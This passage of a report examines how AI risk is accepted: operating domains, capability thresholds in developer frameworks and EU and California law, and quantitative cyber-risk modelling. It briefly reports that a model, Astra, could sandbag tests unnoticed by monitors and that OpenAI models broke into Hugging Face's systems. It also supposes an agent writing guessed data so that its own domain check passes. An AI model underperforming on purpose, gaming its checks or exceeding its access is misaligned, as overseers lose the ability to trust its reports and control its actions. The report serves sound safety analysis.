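Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using Llama-3-8B as the general model and treating non-medical questions as outside the permitted domain. They set k so that every off-topic answer in their test set had a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the prompt. The system then wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers, and its score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

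The limit applies to each off-topic answer separately, so the total rate of off-topic answers can be much higher. In the paper's example, a deployer handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year, so it chooses a limit of about 1 in a billion. At about 315 million requests a year, any one forbidden answer would appear less than once a year on average. But if 1,000 different forbidden answers were each at the limit, the guarantee would allow about 315 forbidden answers a year. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a limit for all forbidden answers together, and they rely on a finite sample of them.

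The guide also lacks context. A guide trained on tax advice would accept "once a year" as an answer to how often to file a tax return, but it would also accept it as an answer to how often to shower, where it is terrible advice. Similarly, "5 mg" and "50 mg" are both plausible medical text. The method can keep the dosing assistant from discussing tax fraud, but it does little to prevent wrong doses, which the hospital's acceptance criterion limits.

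### Deriving a domain from data

Experts can usually give a range for each condition, but often can't describe how the conditions depend on each other. For example, some adults weigh 45 kg and some are 195 cm tall, but few are both that light and that tall. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) instead derives the domain from recorded operation. The method treats each recorded set of conditions as a point and gives it a zone of influence that fades with distance. A new set of conditions gets a score between 0 and 1 from all the zones together, and belongs to the domain if the score is above a threshold. Because the score falls gradually, the system can warn its operators before it leaves the domain.

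They tested the method on the vertical and horizontal components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose true domains they knew. More than 99% of the test conditions it placed inside the domain belonged there. But at the thresholds they calibrated, it included only 59% of the conditions that belonged in the vertical component's domain and 46% for the horizontal, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain. A deployer using such a domain would get few false assurances, but many unnecessary exits if real use went beyond the recorded conditions.

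For the dosing assistant, the method could handle age, weight, kidney function and dose, which are all numbers, but it has no obvious way to handle the wording of a question. Christensen and colleagues also caution that the derived domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If nurses had often asked about newborns and received wrong doses, the domain would include newborns, and someone would still have to exclude them.

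### Categories that the model does not share

An operating domain for driving can specify measurable conditions such as road width and rainfall rate, but nobody has agreed on dimensions for text. Two pharmacists may disagree about whether "Is this dose safe with alcohol?" is a request for a dose or for general advice. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark by keeping only the relevant questions that all three annotators placed in scope. A hospital can't choose the questions it receives, but it could use such disagreements to find which lines of its domain need rewriting. It could also adapt the method in *ODD-diLLMma*, which turns each written condition into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every image, though someone would then have to measure that model's error rate too.

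Even a precise description may omit what affects the model's behaviour. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people describe a domain in human categories, such as fog or rain, whereas a neural network processes arrays of numbers and may fail for reasons unrelated to those categories. In their example, a vision system labels street art on a building as a bus. They expect more detailed human descriptions to fix only a few such gaps and to create false confidence. The images from comma.ai partly support this argument. Of the images on which versions of the software disagreed sharply, 31% in one dataset and 26% in the other were inside the written domain.

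A language model might likewise handle "micrograms" well and "mcg" badly, although the domain permits both. Ryan and McDermid propose probing the model to find the domain in which it actually works, then adding safeguards for the gaps, but they say they don't know how feasible this is. In the meantime, random sampling partly solves the problem. If the hospital tests the assistant on questions drawn at random from its own records, "mcg" appears as often as nurses write it, and the errors it causes count towards the measured error rate even if nobody knows their cause. Sampling doesn't account for rare wordings that the sample misses, or for wordings that become more common after the test.

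### Users and agents that leave the domain

People have reasons to step outside a domain. A nurse with a 17-year-old patient may enter the age as 18 to get an answer. Taking the age from the record prevents this, but the nurse can still use a public chatbot on a phone, where none of the hospital's controls apply. A fallback that leaves the nurse waiting an hour could therefore increase the total risk, even if it works as written. The hospital should measure how often the assistant exits its domain and how long staff then wait for a dose.

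Agents can move the boundary of their operating domain. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent's plans change the world, and so change what it observes next. Suppose the hospital let the dosing assistant update patient records. If a weight was missing, the assistant might fill in a guess, and the check for a recorded weight would then pass. A single domain check at the start of the task would not reveal the problem.

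Bensalem and colleagues propose checking the state of the world against the domain before the agent acts, and setting an "autonomy envelope" that specifies the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the maximum number of steps before the next check. If conditions worsen, the system may only tighten the envelope, hand over to a person or move to a safe state. In their example, a robot in a care home has to visit three rooms. The system blocks one visit because the room is closed for a clinical procedure. A corridor is poorly lit but still within the domain, so the robot may use it at reduced speed. The hospital would also need a rule that the assistant can't write to any data the domain check reads.

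### The cost of a narrow domain

A deployer may lose little by restricting a general-purpose model to a narrow domain. A dosing assistant does not need to write poetry, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical-advice system should be unable to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons. The model's broad training remains useful inside the domain. Emde and colleagues found that their guide model, trained only on medical text, performed much worse on medical questions than the general model it supervised.

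This loss matters to the developer because customers pay for a model that they can use in ways nobody listed. Writing a separate domain for every use would be difficult, since Hsu and colleagues have identified 52 candidate uses in financial services alone and expect the list to grow. Some banks have the same problem on a smaller scale, with platforms where thousands of employees build their own agents. Hsu and colleagues conclude that one profile for such a platform would be too broad to mean anything. They suggest that the platform's owner instead guarantee a ceiling: no agent can exceed a stated level of autonomy without passing a stated gate, take actions outside a stated set, or reach data outside its authorised context. A single counterexample would disprove this guarantee, which would cover only what the agents are unable to do. Each deployer would still have to show that its own agent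 does its job well enough.

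## Setting limits on the model itself: capability thresholds and risk tiers

A hospital can define an operating domain for one assistant, but the developer of the underlying model can't define one for every customer. The companies that build the most advanced models instead ask which abilities would be dangerous with almost any user. They choose a few very severe harms and identify the ability that would make each one more likely. They then decide in advance which safeguards a model with that ability needs, or whether work on it must stop.

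### From a severe harm to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm, and the harm must be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

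Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a route with no precedent. For biological weapons, High means giving a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completing the whole production process without human involvement. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

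In the earlier formula, yearly risk was a sum over every use of the model. A developer that sets a capability threshold looks only at a few uses with enormous severity. It assumes that some people will try to build a weapon, without estimating how many, and tests how much the model could help them.

The developer can run that test before release, and the result is the same whether its customers are hospitals or advertising agencies. Capability thresholds also cover deliberate misuse, which SOTIF excludes, and models that the developer uses only internally, which may still do damage.

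### Deriving the threshold from a tolerable risk

A capability threshold leaves open how much risk is too much. Koessler and colleagues propose setting that limit with a risk threshold. Such a threshold might require, for example, that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. A company that fixes the limit beforehand has less room to persuade itself later that a result is acceptable. It can also divide its safety budget consistently between risks, and replace a safeguard with a better one without changing the limit.

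Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to underestimate them. Setting a risk threshold also requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The developer maps how the model could lead to harm, finds the capability level at which estimated risk would exceed the limit, and identifies safeguards that would bring the risk back down. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

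Invented figures show how this could work. Suppose 100 novices a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in a million chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 10,000. If a regulator allows a model to add at most another 1 in 10,000, a model without safeguards can raise each novice's chance to at most 2 in a million, which becomes the capability threshold. If safeguards keep 9 in 10 novices from getting help, the model can raise the chance for the rest to at most 11 in a million.

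If 1,000 novices try instead of 100, the unprotected model may raise each one's chance to no more than 1.1 in a million. The derivation therefore requires the number of attackers, which is a measure of exposure and one of the facts that a general-purpose developer lacks. A company that sets a capability threshold without the derivation still relies on an unstated guess about that number. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them, which seems right while the inputs are this uncertain.

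### How the companies word their limits

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* came closer to an acceptance criterion than its current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each capability level, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't implement them in time. A later version still allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the next threshold or had the required safeguards.

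Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July edition, version 3.4 (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what would keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

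Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, when a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic weighs the benefits against the harms, which involves the difficult task of estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

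Google DeepMind and Meta also use capability thresholds. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Meta started from catastrophic scenarios in its original Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, and asked whether a model would enable someone to carry one out. The wording for chemical and biological weapons differs:

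| Company and version | Ability that triggers a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | Gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (known weapons) | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep existing protections or improve them |
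| Anthropic, July 2026 (novel weapons) | Replaces scarce world-class experts for a well-funded team, compared with the best AI models of 2023 | Extend the same protections to more uses |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards, reviewed before general release |
| Meta, February 2025 (Critical) | Would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Stop development if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough |

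The terms "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe" leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. Two careful teams could run the same experiment, find that novices with the model completed 30% more of the steps, and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic words its threshold for automated research more exactly. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. For example, if computing power and better algorithms would normally produce a combined ninefold gain in a year, doubling the speed would produce two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Assessors still have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's contribution.

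### OpenAI's Critical threshold in practice

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, an unreleased model. One way a model can meet that threshold is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

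Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. It acted partly because of the threshold and partly because other OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

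On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known software flaws. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI judged in the same post that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and released the model two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026).

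This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, since OpenAI delayed an important product and accepted large costs before any customer had used it. It is weaker evidence that the remaining risk was tolerable. The 2025 framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out. The September post described what the safeguards had to achieve and concluded that Astra's did. Outsiders therefore had a capability threshold in advance, but no standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

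OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards, such as software that screens requests, should stop some of the remaining 8.5%. Without a limit on residual risk, however, there is no way to judge whether the improvement was enough.

OpenAI also found that when testers instructed Astra to deliberately underperform in tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This could not have undermined the decision about Astra, which OpenAI had already placed above the threshold, but it matters more for a model that appears to fall below one. To address this, the 2025 framework has OpenAI either find a testing method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound for the model's ability.

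OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would cap capability, whereas the Critical threshold let OpenAI release Astra once it judged the safeguards sufficient.

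### Acceptance under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a useful first filter but too crude to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's rules on severe risks are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those who prove compliance in other ways.

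Under Commitment 4 of the Code, which covers risk acceptance, the developer must define measurable risk tiers in advance for each systemic risk. It must define them in terms of the model's capabilities, but may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Four risks always need tiers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, the developer may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

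These rules would require changes to some company frameworks. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but a developer that follows the Code needs tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's cybersecurity category has only two levels, and Astra has now reached the upper one, so a developer with the same scale would have to add a third to comply with the Code.

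The developer must also justify how its tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. This partly answers Koopman and Widen's complaint that ISO 26262 lets carmakers clear hazards one at a time. But the Code doesn't explain how to add up the risks, and a developer probably couldn't combine a tier for weapons with a tier for manipulation without first estimating the risk from each.

When developers compare a model with its tiers, they must leave a safety margin between the estimated risk and the limit. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk (the model may become more capable after the assessment), the assessment (testers may not have brought out the model's full ability), and the safeguards (attackers may get round them).

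For example, a developer might start a tier at 50% success on a set of laboratory planning tasks and find that its new model scores 35%. If outsiders can usually raise a model's score by 10 percentage points using better tools, and planned training will add 10 more, the developer should allow for a score of 55%. With a 20-point margin, it would treat any model that scored 30% or more as having reached the tier. Safeguards need a separate margin. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests but only 90% once attackers have adapted, ten times as many get through. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure.

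A developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. It must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, describes the safety margins and lists the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold.

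Models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model get lighter treatment. The reference must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model qualifies for a given risk if it creates no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluations for that risk.

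Comparing a new model with a reference model resembles GAMAB, the railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one. But a railway has an accident record for its old signals, whereas an early model may serve as a reference even if nobody has shown that its risk was tolerable. The Code also lets developers disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, those gains could add up, as marginal risk does when the baseline moves.

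### What the Code leaves to companies and regulators

The Code sets a procedure for accepting risk but lets developers choose the tiers, the safety margin and the level of risk they consider acceptable. Developers can also estimate risk with a score such as "moderate" instead of a number. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a template for a safety framework based mainly on the Code. The template has headings for acceptance decisions and forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers, but a company could fill in every heading and still choose lenient limits.

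Much therefore depends on whether regulators challenge those choices. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's power to fine their developers applies only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and recruit technical experts on much better terms. Officials would need that expertise to dispute whether a developer's 20-point margin was appropriate.

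### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more specific about the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

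A cyberattack carried out by a model by itself that destroyed $5 billion of property would meet the Californian definition of catastrophic risk but fall far short of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with the Californian definition in separate documents.

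HSE also uses a figure of 50 deaths for large industrial accidents, but pairs it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 sets no frequency, so it defines how bad a catastrophe is without limiting how likely one may be. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They may use several tiers, and the law doesn't prescribe where to set the thresholds.

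The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds it legally unclear what would count as a violation. It is easier to prove that a developer broke a promise to stop at a stated test score than a promise to act "as appropriate", so the fines may encourage vague wording.

### Scores for risk tolerance

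The same assessment, which the organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, shows how vague the wording already was. Its researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve:

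| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies can copy much of risk governance, such as audits and a chief risk officer, from older industries. Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting limits, has the lowest score even when all best practices are combined. No company scored as high as 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

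To score well there, a company would have to state the greatest risk it accepts as a probability and a severity. It would also have to pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards, and explain why meeting the standard keeps the risk within the limit. Most companies instead used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company's choice of safeguards then determines how much risk it accepts, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a revised framework allows more risk. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

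The scores call for some caution. The researchers measured the frameworks against an ideal that Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, had helped develop, and they scored what companies had written rather than what they did. A company could improve its score by writing down a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, even if it couldn't tell whether it met that limit. The low marks for risk tolerance therefore partly reflect how hard these risks are to estimate. Companies can measure capabilities, however, so this difficulty doesn't excuse vague capability thresholds.

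### Harms that capability thresholds miss

Even a precise capability threshold measures only part of the risk. If two developers have equally capable models, and one gives access only to vetted security teams while the other publishes the weights, both models cross the same threshold but the second is much easier to misuse. The same ability can also reduce harm. Astra's ability to find software flaws is useful to people who repair them, so OpenAI planned to give selected testers, and later more defenders, access to its advanced functions. Developers can respond that a threshold only triggers safeguards, which they can fit to how they release the model, but then the decision to accept the risk depends mostly on how well the safeguards work.

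A developer can also only set thresholds for harms it has thought of. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named harms that meet all five of its criteria. A danger that nobody knows how to measure fails one of these criteria, however serious it is. OpenAI partly addresses this with a separate list of abilities to research, including acting independently for long periods and undermining safeguards. SaferAI's researchers found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The EU Code, however, requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

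Almost all ordinary accidents fall outside these limits. The unchecked dosing assistant in the earlier example injured about 36 people a year. If 100 similar services used the same model, they would injure about 3,600 a year, which would reach OpenAI's threshold of "thousands of people" if the injuries were grave. But medical staff made dosing errors long before AI, so the harm is not "net new". The harm would not meet California's definition either, because the patients are injured one at a time and in none of the ways SB 53 lists.

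A capability threshold would be the wrong way to limit these accidents. The assistant injures people because it isn't good enough at its task, so a more capable model would probably injure fewer. The patients need a maximum error rate instead, which depends on the hospital and its checks.

Violations of people's rights are a similar case. A recruitment tool can rank women below equally qualified men without any advanced ability. The EU Code includes discrimination and privacy among the examples that developers must consider when they look for systemic risks, but a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Bias in recruitment would therefore probably not qualify. Other parts of EU law cover it, and they mostly regulate the recruitment tool and the employer that uses it.

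## Turning harm scenarios into numbers

SaferAI recommends that companies state their maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. A company that does this must estimate its model's risk in the same terms. The earlier formula for yearly risk adds up the harm from every use of a model, but nobody can list every use before release, so risk modellers use a small set of scenarios instead. Each scenario is a specific chain of events that ends in a measurable loss, and the modellers estimate how often it would happen and how much damage it would do.

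### From a scenario to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by researchers at SaferAI, divides this work into six steps. They tested the method on cyberattacks and expect it to work for the other severe risks in the EU Code, but do not claim the same for bias or job losses.

Analysts begin by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations with the researchers' lists. They then drop the implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded military network, and favour those that are common in past records or in which a language model would help most.

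They then break each scenario into four parameters:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Analysts estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because a model might draw in new criminals or let existing ones work faster. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on a series of steps. If every step must succeed, analysts multiply the chances of the steps, estimating each on the assumption that the previous ones worked. For example, three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 10% give a 2% chance of success.

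The third step is to set the pre-AI baseline, which an outside expert then reviews. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert. The expert objected to all three.

Next, analysts choose test results that could indicate how much a model changes each parameter. They mostly use benchmarks, which are cheap to repeat for every new model. Experiments that compare people working with and without a model are more informative, but they cost more and soon go out of date.

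Experts link the benchmark to the parameter by estimating, for each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, what the parameter would be if that task were the hardest a model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group discusses the answers, and then each expert revises their own. Analysts can use the results to estimate the parameter for a new model from its benchmark score.

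The last step is a simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and calculates the loss. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of possible yearly losses, which is wider if the experts disagree.

### A worked example with fraud

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of payment fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is

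1,000 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million.

With the help of a new model, criminals make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed:

1,500 × 0.03 × $500,000 = $22.5 million.

The model therefore adds $12.5 million a year. The extra attempts and the higher success rate would each have added $5 million on their own. The remaining $2.5 million comes from the two effects combined, and an assessor who tested each effect separately would miss it.

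Suppose the developer has set a risk tier that starts at $15 million of added losses a year. If only the success rate with the model changes, the results are:

| Success rate with the model | Total loss a year | Added loss a year | Reaches the $15 million tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $15 million | $5 million | No |
| 2.5% | $18.75 million | $8.75 million | No |
| 3% | $22.5 million | $12.5 million | No |
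| 3.5% | $26.25 million | $16.25 million | Yes |
| 4% | $30 million | $20 million | Yes |

The answer changes at a success rate of about 3.3%. An experiment would need about 10,000 attempts to measure a rate of 3% to within a third of a percentage point, and experts are unlikely to estimate the rate that closely.

The other parameters are uncertain too. Suppose experts are 90% confident in each of these ranges: 1,200 to 2,000 attempts, a success rate of 2% to 5%, and a loss of $300,000 to $800,000 per fraud. Multiplying the lowest values gives $7.2 million, and multiplying the highest gives $80 million. But if the three parameters are independent, they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range is also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a simulation would give a 90% range of roughly $12 million to $49 million. After subtracting the baseline, the added loss is between about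 $2 million and $39 million, so the tier is well inside the range.

An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. The added $12.5 million could be 25 more frauds a year, or a 1 in 80 chance each year of one loss of $1 billion. Only the $1 billion loss could come close to meeting California's definition of a catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends modelling such extreme outcomes separately, because experts' ranges for an average probably understate them.

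### Nine models of cyberattacks

The same team applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), building nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated the yearly loss from each without useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest tasks they had chosen from two benchmarks.

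The best AI of 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The hypothetical AI generally raised it further. No single parameter explained the increases across the scenarios, and more skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less from AI than beginners did.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated loss fell. One reason was a judgment that the AI tools of the time would get in the attackers' way. Another was an accident of the method. For quantities such as damage, the simulation calculates an average from the lowest value a, the best guess m and the highest value b:

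average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the best guess is $1 million and the range is $0.5 million to $10 million, the average is about $2.4 million. If the best guess stays the same but the upper end drops to $2 million, the average falls to about $1.1 million. Some of the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than the baseline, so the calculated risk fell partly because the estimators were more confident.

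Most of these estimators were experts simulated by a language model. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

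The uncertainty was also large within each group. The ranges generally widened as the assumed AI became more capable. In the human experts' results, the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very bad outcomes dominated the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

The figures for "the best AI" are also out of date. In October 2025, the best models solved about 55% of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5% of those in the other. Newer models such as OpenAI's Astra are probably closer to the hypothetical AI.

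### Methods from nuclear power and aerospace

Engineers have long estimated the risk of accidents that have never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, says the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind for reactors in 1975. The study used event trees, which start from a fault and branch forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers then combined the probabilities of these failures.

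*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reasoning in both directions but changes how assessors find and score the risks. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, like a reactor's pumps and valves, so assessors work through a list of the system's abilities, its knowledge, its access to the outside world, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from poor performance at useful tasks, such as recommending the wrong dose of a medicine, as well as harm from dangerous abilities.

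Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands, most of which differ by a factor of ten or more. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands to exact probabilities, which would suggest more precision than anyone has. They also choose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few in detail.

When assessors still disagree after discussion, they record the highest well-justified estimate. The summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that many minor risks can't dilute a serious one. This approach is cautious about each scenario but can understate the total risk. If ten separate scenarios each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing the same harm in a year, the combined chance is almost 1 in 200, yet the summary would show the level for 1 in 2,000.

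### Shared causes and Bayesian networks

As with the SOTIF formula, multiplying average probabilities can give the wrong answer, in this case because success at each step may have a common cause. Suppose the fraud has two steps and half the criminals have obtained a model without safeguards. Each step works 30% of the time for criminals with the model and 5% of the time for the rest, or 17.5% on average. Multiplying 17.5% by itself gives a success rate of 3.1% for the whole fraud. But criminals with the model complete both steps 9% of the time and the others 0.25% of the time, which averages 4.6%. In the earlier example, this difference raises the added loss from about $13 million to almost $25 million, which is above the tier.

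A Bayesian network can represent this in a diagram where each point stands for an uncertain fact and arrows show which facts affect the probability of others. An arrow would run from "has the model" to each step. Analysts can also update the network with evidence. If they learn that a criminal has completed the first step, the chance that the criminal has the model rises from 50% to 86%, and the chance of completing the second step rises from 17.5% to 26%.

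The nine cyber models are simple Bayesian networks. Experts estimate the probability of each step given success in the previous one, which could correct the error above if they reason carefully. But the models don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier crimes may attract more criminals.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using larger networks to set the limits themselves. These networks can include defences as well as attacks, and can combine evidence from benchmarks, expert testing and real incidents. They would estimate the probability that the threat has passed a stated limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The paper illustrates the approach with phishing but doesn't propose a definitive limit.

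Larger networks need much more information. A fact with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other are hard to represent.

### Missing scenarios and uncertain evidence

A set of scenarios never covers every way a model could cause harm. Participants in the workshop thought many current methods therefore give something closer to a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

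*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests accounting for this by working out how each scenario relates to the wider category it represents. If the payment fraud makes up a fifth of all losses from cybercrime, a developer with an overall limit of $75 million might allow $15 million for the fraud. But this assumes the model increases other crimes in the same proportion, and leaves no room in the limit for new ones.

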